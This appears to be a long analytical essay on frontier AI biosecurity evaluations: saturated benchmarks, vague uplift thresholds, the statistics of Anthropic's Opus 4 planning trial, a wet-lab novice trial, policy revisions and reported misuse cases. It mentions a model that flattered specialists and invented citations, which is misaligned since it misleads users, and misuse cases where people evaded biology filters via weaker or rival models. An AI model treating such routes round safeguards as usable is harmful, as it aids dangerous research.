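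Most other public tests left less room for scores to improve. Ho and Berg found that AI systems, which mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, had come to score clearly above them on most of the biology benchmarks they examined. Automatically marked questions of this kind made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some tests also poorly represented the work a real attacker would do. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

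A more recent study suggests that high-quality answers may reveal little about uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon. Experts rated 19% of the model's assistance in biology as at least equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but the researchers found no material improvement in the biological attack plans that novices wrote with its help.

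Vague thresholds cause doubts that better tests can't remove. OpenAI's High threshold refers to assistance that "enables" novices to create known threats, but it doesn't specify what share of novices the model must enable, which could be anywhere from one in ten thousand to nearly all. Suppose a perfect study showed that a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. That would be a tenfold increase, but 9,999 out of 10,000 novices would still fail. Whether that is "meaningful" assistance depends partly on how many people would try, which the threshold doesn't include.

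Thresholds for hacking have similar faults. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed company policies and objected to undefined words such as "material" and "significant", which companies could interpret differently as models improve. They also found that many policies don't specify what they compare a model with, or whether a threshold applies to a novice or an expert using it.

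A few companies have tried numerical thresholds. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI suggested in an early version of its framework that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks, but later dropped the figure.

Jackson and colleagues also object to treating a threshold as yes-or-no. They suggest Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that testers update as evidence comes in. A company could then report that the chance of serious danger had risen from, say, 5% to 20%, which would be more informative than "cannot rule out". The figures would still depend heavily on expert guesses where data are scarce, as they are for biological attacks.

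Amazon's study set a more exact threshold. Before collecting data, Gupta and colleagues decided that uplift would count as material only if the model improved a measure of the plans by at least 10% of that measure's range. The improvement also had to be statistically significant, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Another team might have chosen 5% or 20%, but readers can at least see the number and dispute it.

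### Reading the planning trial as a statistical test

The planning trial was probably the most important test of Opus 4, but it was small, so its result was very uncertain. The averages were 25% (± 13) with only the internet and 63% (± 13) with Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times, just below the acceptable limit of 2.8. We need a margin of error for the ratio to judge how confident we can be that the true uplift is below that limit.

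The system card does not define the ± sign. The number after it could be a standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores varied, or a 95% confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty in a group's average. The card also gives group sizes only as 8 to 10 people.

If ± is a standard deviation and each group had nine members, the standard error of each average (how far it is likely to be off by chance) is 13 divided by the square root of 9, or about 4.3 percentage points. That is 17% of the internet-only average and 7% of the Opus 4 average. The combined error in the ratio is the square root of 0.17² + 0.07², or about 0.19 on a logarithmic scale. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, so dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 1.44 gives a range of roughly 1.7 to 3.6.

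If ± is already a 95% interval, the averages are less certain and the range is wider. The table gives both versions of the range for each model, calculated from the rounded averages.

| Meaning of ± | Uplift with Sonnet 4, 95% range | Uplift with Opus 4, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.1 to 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| 95% interval | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |

These ranges are approximate, and methods designed for very small samples would widen them somewhat. Both ranges for Opus 4 include the limit of 2.8. If we start with no view about the true uplift, the chance that it exceeds the limit is about 29% on the first reading and 36% on the second. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass.

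For Sonnet 4, the meaning of ± matters more. If it is a standard deviation, the whole range is below the 2.8 limit and the trial supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model under ASL-2. If it is a 95% interval, the range just includes the limit, and the trial alone could not have cleared Sonnet 4 either.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the uplift from Opus 4 as statistically significant and that from Sonnet 4 as not significant. This fits the second reading better, because with a standard deviation of 11 to 13 points, Sonnet 4's 17-point lead over the internet-only group would have been significant.

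The trial would also have cast doubt on many safer models. A model with a true uplift of exactly 2 is well inside the acceptable zone. But if testers cleared a model only when its whole 95% range was below 2.8, then with nine people in each group they would fail to clear this one about 60% of the time on the first reading of ± and about 80% on the second, mostly because the trial was so small.

Anthropic's trial would have had to be much larger to put the whole range for Opus 4 below 2.8. If the averages had stayed the same, it would have needed more than 100 people in each group, or more than 250 if ± is a 95% interval. Amazon's study was unusually large, with 527 participants in all and about 45 in each biology group, but groups of that size would still have left Opus 4 with a range of at least 2.1 to 3.0.

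Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT criticise the samples in published uplift studies, including Anthropic's. They want researchers to choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. When a study finds no significant effect, they want researchers to also run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is small enough to be acceptable. A standard test starts by assuming that a model gives no uplift and checks whether the data contradict that. For safety, it makes more sense to start by assuming that the uplift is too large and require the data to show otherwise.

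The choice matters because a small trial often contradicts neither assumption. With the same data, one company could then report that it found no significant uplift and another that it could not rule out danger.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, Amazon's rule requires evidence of danger, and a model counts as giving material uplift only if it passes several demanding statistical tests. Gupta and colleagues applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. Amazon's finding of no material uplift in biology therefore doesn't show that the uplift was negligible.

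However, Amazon required a fairly small improvement, so a gain that Anthropic considered acceptable could have been large enough to qualify. If the score in Anthropic's trial counted as one of Amazon's measures, a material improvement would be 10 percentage points. Opus 4 raised scores by 38 points and Sonnet 4 by 17. Amazon still might not have classified either model as dangerous, because it also required an improvement in revised plans, which Anthropic's trial did not test.

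*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes detecting a difference between two models from putting a limit on how often a model does harm. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous prompts. A test with 400 prompts has only about a 19% chance of detecting that another model's rate is half as high. But if a model gives no harmful answers in 400 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1%. In this example, detecting the difference is harder than setting the limit. In Anthropic's trial, it was easy to show that Opus 4 helped but hard to show that the help was below the limit of 2.8 times, because the result was so close to it.

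### What the trial could not have found

The trial also had little chance of showing that a model was dangerous. The card does not give the maximum score, but if it was 100%, the uplift could not have exceeded 4 times, which is below the upper line of 5. Reaching that line would have required a starting average of 20% or less.

Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, does not solve the problem. Ho and Berg suggested that the company might calculate raw uplift by dividing the gain in score by the score with the model. In that case, the threshold is equivalent to a fivefold increase, since going from 1 to 5 is a gain of 4, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. Opus 4's result would be 0.60. If raw uplift is instead the gain in score, the group with Claude would have had to average 105% to reach the threshold.

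The trial could therefore only have found Opus 4's uplift acceptable or been inconclusive. An average of up to 70% would have counted as acceptable, and even 100% would have been inconclusive. Anthropic described human uplift trials as typical rule-in tests, but with this baseline the trial could work only as a rule-out test. We can't take comfort, then, from Opus 4 not reaching the upper line.

Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendations face the same limit. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that researchers might want to detect. With a 25% baseline and a maximum score of 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, so adding participants would not help. Researchers would need a harder task or a different measure.

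The ranges above also leave out uncertainty from marking. Anthropic's original report on Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 2.1, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. After Deloitte updated its marking scheme, Anthropic gave the figure as 1.53. Both figures appear to come from the same plans. If so, the new marking scheme alone reduced the uplift by more than a quarter, which is a bigger difference than the gap of about a tenth between Opus 4's result and the acceptable limit.

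Measured uplift also depends on the task. In a later Anthropic trial, in which people worked on reconstructing a virus, Opus 4 gave an uplift of 1.82 times. The 2.53 ratio therefore describes Opus 4 on one task under one marking scheme. The 2.8 limit makes sense only for that task and scheme, and Anthropic has not published how it calculated the limit.

### How much should doubt change our minds?

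We can put these points together using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much to change our view of a claim after getting new evidence. To use it, we need the probability we gave the claim beforehand, the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company then says it can't rule this out. If the model has crossed the threshold, a careful company will almost certainly have doubts, so we can set that probability at 95%. To update our estimate, we also need the false-alarm rate, which is how often the company would have the same doubts about a model that has not crossed the threshold.

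Suppose the tests are good and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have crossed the threshold, and the company cannot rule out danger for 190 of them. It also cannot rule out danger for 80 of the 800 that have not crossed it. So 190 of the 270 models it cannot rule out have crossed the threshold, and the company's statement should raise our estimate of the chance that a model has crossed it from 20% to about 70%.

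Now suppose the tests are saturated, and the company has doubts about 80% of the models that have not crossed the threshold. It still has doubts about the same 190 dangerous models, but also about 640 safe ones, so only about 23% of the 830 models it doubts are dangerous. The company is just as careful as before and its statement is just as true, but the statement barely changes our estimate.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially gave the claim a 5% chance would end up at about 33% with the good tests and 6% with the saturated ones. A sceptic and a worried expert can therefore reason correctly from the same announcement and still disagree.

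These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real false-alarm rate. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 and all its earlier models, so it did not have doubts about everything it tested, but these were mostly weaker models, which are easy to clear. We would need to know how often it would have doubts about a safe model as generally capable as Opus 4. The calculation for the planning trial suggests that this could be quite often.

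The false-alarm rate also rises over time if models improve while the tests stay the same. By February 2026, models were passing most of Anthropic's quick biology tests, so almost any new leading model would leave the company unable to rule out danger. A company's first statement that it can't rule out danger is therefore better evidence than its fifth. If a company still says this in 2026, we learn little about whether its newest model is more dangerous than the last.

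The company's doubt summarizes its test results, so readers who have already taken the published scores into account would be counting the same evidence twice if they made a second, equally large adjustment for the doubt. The statement adds information only to the extent that the company knows more than it has published. Anthropic did know more, since it withheld some results and thresholds as too sensitive, though it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 should have changed our view very little, because the model's published biology scores nearly matched o3's.

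A company that doesn't look for danger won't report that it can't rule danger out. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information about biological risk tests from four of the eight companies they examined: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Effort also varied among companies that do test. Anthropic reported ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. When a company first expressed doubt therefore depended on how hard it looked as well as how capable its models were.

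### What does a decision to add safeguards reveal?

A company's decision to add safeguards may be even weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than its stated doubt, because a sensible company will take precautions against unlikely disasters.

A simple rule shows how unlikely danger can be and still justify extra safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and L the expected loss if the company releases a dangerous model without the safeguards. L accounts for the chance that nobody tries to misuse the model. Let r be the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and c their cost. The company should activate the safeguards when p × L × r is greater than c.

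Suppose a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of $10 billion, and safeguards costing $20 million would prevent half of it. Adding them makes sense if p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 0.4%, since 0.4% of $5 billion is $20 million. A company that was 99% sure its model was safe should still activate them. If the safeguards cost ten times as much, the required probability rises to 4%, which is still low. A severe pandemic could easily cause more than $10 billion in losses, and a larger expected loss would lower the required probability.

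I made up these figures to show how the rule works, and Anthropic did not say that it used such a calculation. But its publications suggest that the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards was manageable. It wrote in 2026 that it had introduced them at "reasonable costs" to its operations. Before launch, it expected the new filters to need only moderate extra computing power and to block legitimate requests in a narrow range of conversations. The safeguards were also provisional, so the company was not committing to keep them indefinitely.

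The rule also leaves out benefits that do not depend on the model being dangerous, such as the practice that Anthropic wanted. If that practice is worth b, the company should activate the safeguards when p × L × r + b is greater than c. When b alone exceeds c, activation makes sense even for a model that is certainly safe, so we cannot infer anything about p from the decision.

The decision not to protect Sonnet 4 in the same way may reveal more about Anthropic's beliefs. Anthropic was already getting practice with the safeguards from Opus 4, so it had less to gain by covering a second model. If the company followed the rule with the figures above, it must have thought the chance of Sonnet 4 being dangerous was below 0.4%. That would be a confident judgment about a model with two scores in a doubtful range. The real costs of the safeguards may have been higher, and Anthropic's policy depends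 on whether a model is far enough below a threshold, not on whether safeguards are worth the money. Still, a company has to be confident about a model to leave safeguards off, but not to add them.

### Reasons to overstate or understate the danger

Companies also have interests that could affect what they report. A safety-minded company gains credibility by being seen to act early, and a warning that a model might be dangerous implies that the model is powerful.

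Anthropic also had a political reason to exaggerate the danger. It had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. A dramatic finding would have helped, but the company reported a weaker one and later admitted that its uncertainty had left it with a weak case for action across the industry. This is some evidence that it did not exaggerate in its formal reports, though its staff sometimes used stronger language in interviews.

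Companies also have reasons to understate danger. Ho and Berg point out that they may test too little, or report too little of what they find, to avoid the extra work that safeguards bring. Safeguards can also annoy customers and slow releases while competitors keep releasing models. Readers have few ways to check, because companies often leave out even details that wouldn't help an attacker, such as the highest possible score in a trial. Ho and Berg would trust tests by outside bodies more, such as government institutes, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, but these groups test less often and may not get access to a model before its release.

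A company may also prefer doubt to a clear finding because the finding can trigger other commitments. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic revised that commitment in 2024, and when it released Opus 4, its policy contained thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests originally promised. Under the 2023 wording, it would have mattered a good deal whether Opus 4 had reached ASL-3 or was only receiving ASL-3 protection as a precaution.

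These opposing pressures may not cancel out, because they affect different choices. The hope of a better reputation mostly affects how a company presents a precaution it has decided to take, while the wish to avoid costs is more likely to affect how thoroughly it tests and which models it releases without extra protection. I am therefore more suspicious when a company reports no problem and gives little detail than when it publishes a detailed safety report and admits doubt.

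### Weak evidence and a justified precaution

In a review for Epoch AI published three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg judged that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 protections.

Both conclusions can be right because they answer different questions. Claiming strong evidence that models enable amateurs would require a high probability of danger, but a precaution requires only a probability too high to ignore, which was less than 1% in the example above. The weaknesses that stop a test from proving danger also stop it from proving safety. Ho and Berg could not rule out the risk either. They thought the results made it plausible, particularly since models had outperformed expert virologists on a difficult test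 of practical knowledge.

Ho and Berg took two objections from sceptics seriously. One is that making a weapon requires manual skill, which people acquire through practice and which written tests do not measure. The other is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg agreed that the companies' tests largely missed both obstacles. But they noted that expert virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

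If these obstacles are as large as the sceptics believe, a model could do very well on every test that Anthropic ran and still give an amateur little help. The most direct way to find out is to test whether a model helps novices do the work in a laboratory. Ho and Berg recommended such studies, perhaps every six months, but warned that they could mislead in either direction. Giving participants a working laboratory may exaggerate the danger, because it removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face. The results may also understate the danger if the trial lasts only a few weeks, since a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer.

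## Did later evidence show whether the 2025 models were dangerous in biology?

In June 2025 Ho and Berg called for studies of novices in a working laboratory, and the largest such study to date began that month. Its results, which came out in February 2026, suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices some help with laboratory work, though much less than experts had expected. The results are too uncertain to show whether Claude Opus 4 had reached Anthropic's threshold.

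Anthropic has not resolved its doubt about Opus 4. By the second half of 2026, it was treating its newest models as if they had crossed the novice threshold, and the harder question had become how much they could help trained scientists.

### A trial in a working laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small pilot from the year before. Eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. This hinted that a lack of hands-on skill might hold novices back less than many experts thought. Eight people doing simple tasks provide little evidence, so the company agreed to co-sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, alongside the non-profit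 Sentinel Bio.

The larger study is almost certainly the trial in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which both organisations funded. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The laboratory ran 39 four-hour sessions for them between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3. The filters that normally block dangerous biological answers were turned off.

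The tasks followed the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble two loops of DNA, and get cells to produce virus particles. A fifth task was to measure RNA. Nobody gave them protocols or explained the equipment, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

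The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by about two and a half.

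Other results favoured the models. Among participants with access to models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was significant. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

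The models did poorly at helping participants assemble DNA. They often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, so participants who used them placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

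### What the trial can exclude

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. Given that result, the true rate for novices like these, in a laboratory like this one and over the same eight weeks, is unlikely to be above about 13%. The trial is therefore good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not make an ordinary beginner likely to succeed.

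The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Because so few participants finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tripling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Most novices would still fail, but a government worried about the few who try might well consider that increase significant assistance.

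We can apply the calculation we used for a company's statement of doubt to the trial result. Suppose someone in May 2025 put the chance that the models were dangerous at 20%, where "dangerous" means tripling a novice's odds. The trial had a 27% chance of missing an effect that large, and about a 95% chance of detecting no effect if the models were useless. Its result should then lower the estimate from 20% to about 7%. If "dangerous" means doubling the odds, the estimate falls only to about 14%. The result is reassuring under either definition, but even 7% is well above the level at which cheap safeguards make sense.

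The upper limit of 2.62 from the laboratory is for a ratio of people who finished, while the 2.8 that Anthropic called acceptable in its 2025 planning trial applies only to marks on a written plan. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that Opus 4 had passed.

The trial also can't show whether any single model was dangerous, because participants switched freely between models. They could use both Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had cleared, and Opus 4, which it had not. The same limit applies to OpenAI's decisions that summer. Participants had used o3 throughout and GPT-5 from the day of its release, so the modest result is some evidence against both having been far over the High threshold, but it can't distinguish between them.

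The study's tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. But participants had only 156 hours, while Anthropic's threshold covers attackers with up to a year. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work, although those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

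The trial partly supports both sides of the dispute about manual skill. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such skills can be learned only from another person. But nearly everyone failed at assembling the DNA and at producing the virus, and these failures were far more common than the researchers' advisers and pilot tests had suggested.

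### Stronger models arrived first

OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial's last session, and the organisers added both. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, Anthropic's leading model was Claude Opus 4.6, and the company listed even Opus 4.5 as a legacy model. Anthropic blamed this delay when laboratory evidence failed to resolve its doubts.

The delay matters more if the result is reassuring than if it is alarming. Newer models are mostly more capable than older ones, so if the trial had shown that Opus 4 greatly helped novices, we could have assumed the same of Opus 4.6. But a finding that Opus 4 gave little help wouldn't show that Opus 4.6 is safe, because the newer model may help them more.

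The delay hardly matters for the historical question. Researchers could still run a larger trial with Opus 4 to find out what it was capable of in May 2025, which would help to locate the danger level. But a company deciding about its next release has little reason to pay for that, and Anthropic has moved away from such trials. In its first Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all its models together, Anthropic explained in February 2026 that it requires ASL-3 safeguards for any model about as capable as Opus 4 or more so. It judges this from automated tests and saves the expensive trials of novice uplift for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. For Opus 4.6, the report reused the Opus 4 figures from the planning trial and Deloitte's interviews.

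This saves money and errs on the side of caution. It also means the company had stopped gathering evidence that could have confirmed or removed its original doubt.

### Neither a strong case for danger nor one for safety

Meanwhile, scores on the automated tests had kept rising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89% on the first of the two long virology tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 91% on the second, well over the 80% threshold, where Opus 4's 72% had been inconclusive. Opus 4.6 also beat the human level on all four parts of LAB-Bench, including interpreting figures, which had been Opus 4's weak point.

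Anthropic did not take those scores as proof that the models met the novice threshold, although read literally they show that. It wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold, but that it was highly uncertain about this and remained unsure how much risk even Opus 4 had posed. In 2025 it had already voiced doubts about practical know-how and about what tests reveal. It now also cited uncertainty about who the attackers would be and how skilled.

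This was the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in the same month. The company could easily justify its own precaution on that basis, but it conceded that it had little evidence to persuade anyone else with. The difference is partly in who bears the burden. A company can choose to accept a modest burden because of a small chance of disaster. If it asks a government to impose that burden on all its competitors, they will want to know what it has found, and are unlikely to be persuaded by its inability to rule out the danger.

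Besides the ambiguity, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safety requirements at higher levels that no company could meet by itself. RAND says, for example, that the strictest security standard it defined is not currently possible to meet. Better evidence about Opus 4 might therefore not have changed much in practice.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic responded by rewriting its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, keeps capability thresholds but makes less depend on whether a model has crossed them. It also drops the old series of future safety levels. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which is usually to make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic gives its overall judgement in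 a Risk Report every three to six months.

Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against the risk of novices making known weapons. Its leading models already had those safeguards, so learning whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would no longer change how the company handles later models.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the case for and against Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. They worried most about the loss of an implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it would have been costly. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway would not cause the same reaction. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own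 progress, and they fear that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The defence is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to decide that the evidence was unclear, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might force the company to stop work. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more favourable, particularly because they think the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals add a good deal of value and help make up for what was lost. On balance, they also prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They add that the old promise already had an exception for cases where competitors pressed ahead without similar safeguards.

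How Anthropic now writes about biology gives the defenders some support. "Potentially do meet" is a stronger claim than "cannot rule out", and later statements were stronger still. But the models were also becoming more capable, so we can't tell how much of the new frankness comes from the new policy.

Anthropic has since revised version 3 four times, and some of the changes strengthen outside checks. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. In July it required itself to disclose when it removes material from the public version, according to the policy's list of changes. The most important revision for biology came in May, when Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapons.

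### From novices to experts

By 2026 Anthropic had two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is essentially the 2025 novice threshold without its nuclear and radiological parts. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons and replaced the old threshold for state programmes.

In May 2025 the company ruled out the higher level of danger with some confidence. The Risk Report of February 2026 still put Opus 4.6 below that level, but several of the supporting results had weakened. Opus 4 had scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational tasks, while Opus 4.6 scored above it on all six and above the upper line on three. The evidence that held up came from a trial in which people with doctorates used Claude to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and an average of 1.8 or more was enough to rule out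 the danger. Specialists who questioned the model found that it really helped with the speed and breadth of research, but also that it flattered them, invented citations and could not reliably tell a valuable idea from an implausible one.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3. The assessment included two new uplift trials, one of them on virology protocols. In *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, hugobowne describes the novice threshold as likely crossed and notes that the model had saturated many of the tests. Anthropic used more guarded wording for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which it said it would "treat" as having CB-1 capabilities.

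Anthropic was more direct about the higher threshold, CB-2. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made this kind of affirmative claim of danger about novices in 2025.

This order fits what OpenAI's outside specialists said about ChatGPT agent, that people with training stood to gain most. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because an expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while a beginner may be unable to do either. A model may therefore become dangerous when used by a capable team before it helps an amateur much, even though the companies' thresholds put the amateur first.

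A model can significantly help such actors and remain below the threshold partly because the threshold was revised in May 2026. The February threshold was the ability to "significantly help" actors such as expert-backed teams make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the revised wording, a model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. A well-funded team would have to be able to use it to do, from start to finish, work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This demands more of the model, but the revision also reduced the level of harm required, to consequences comparable with those of COVID-19. Anthropic says the new version tracks the threat better, and it is more specific. However, findings of "not crossed" from February and August refer to different thresholds, and Mythos 5 might have come close to the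 February one.

The August 2026 Risk Report kept to this position. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the novice threshold, but did not say that they could replace the scarce expertise. It rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. These ratings take safeguards into account, so they don't estimate what the models could do without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the safeguards had had a serious gap, although Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had misused it.

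In his review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He discussed the rewritten thresholds under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", which fairly describes how Anthropic had handled its rule-in lines since Opus 4.

The table shows how Anthropic's judgements changed.

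| Model | Help to novices with known weapons | Help to expert teams or states |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Could not rule out | Ruled out |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Potentially over the threshold | Below, with substantial uncertainty |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | Treated as over the threshold | Below, but much less clearly |
| Fable 5.1 (2026) | Same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5 | Below, with some uncertainty |

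### The misuse cases of September 2026

All of this evidence comes from tests, but in September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, an account of what people had tried to do with its models. The report includes five biological cases, and Anthropic believed that no AI developer had made such a disclosure before.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity, and planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that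 Claude would refuse.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because filters protected the stronger models, the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, both of which Anthropic had kept under ASL-2. It judged that they gave mostly clerical help.

The filters did little to hinder the other three, because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons. In about an hour, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins with possible medical uses, and one of them told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports.

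The original chikungunya request was blocked, but in most of the other cases Claude did much of the work before Anthropic banned the accounts. The headline of an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), therefore suggests more success than Anthropic had.

The cases are solid evidence that trained scientists with links to state institutions want these models enough to hide their identities and locations to get them, but much weaker evidence that the models are dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant any harm, and the same experiments could lead to vaccines or painkillers. It also chose the most notable cases it had. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not measure how much faster or better anyone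 worked with Claude. Because the researchers were working scientists, the cases don't show whether a model would enable a novice.

Anthropic's later disclosure did not retract the 2025 decision. It said tests had clearly shown Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 to be "well below the threshold" for dangerous research, but that threshold is for meaningful help to a sophisticated user, which the company had already ruled out for Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 was a response to the doubt about novices, and the next sentence of the disclosure still gives that as the purpose of the safeguards. For its current models, Anthropic wrote, it could no longer offer the same assurance about sophisticated users either, so it had restricted a much wider range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5, again as a precaution.

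## What happened when the same doubt arose over hacking and AI research?

More than a year after Anthropic and OpenAI first wrote that they could not rule out biological danger, neither had settled the question for the models that raised it. In August 2026 OpenAI also could not rule out that a new model had reached its highest threshold for hacking, but 25 days later it concluded that the model had. In AI research, Anthropic has kept finding that its models are below its threshold, though its tests support that finding less and less.

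### High in cybersecurity, as a precaution

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations. The first model OpenAI treated as High in this field was GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, followed on 5 March.

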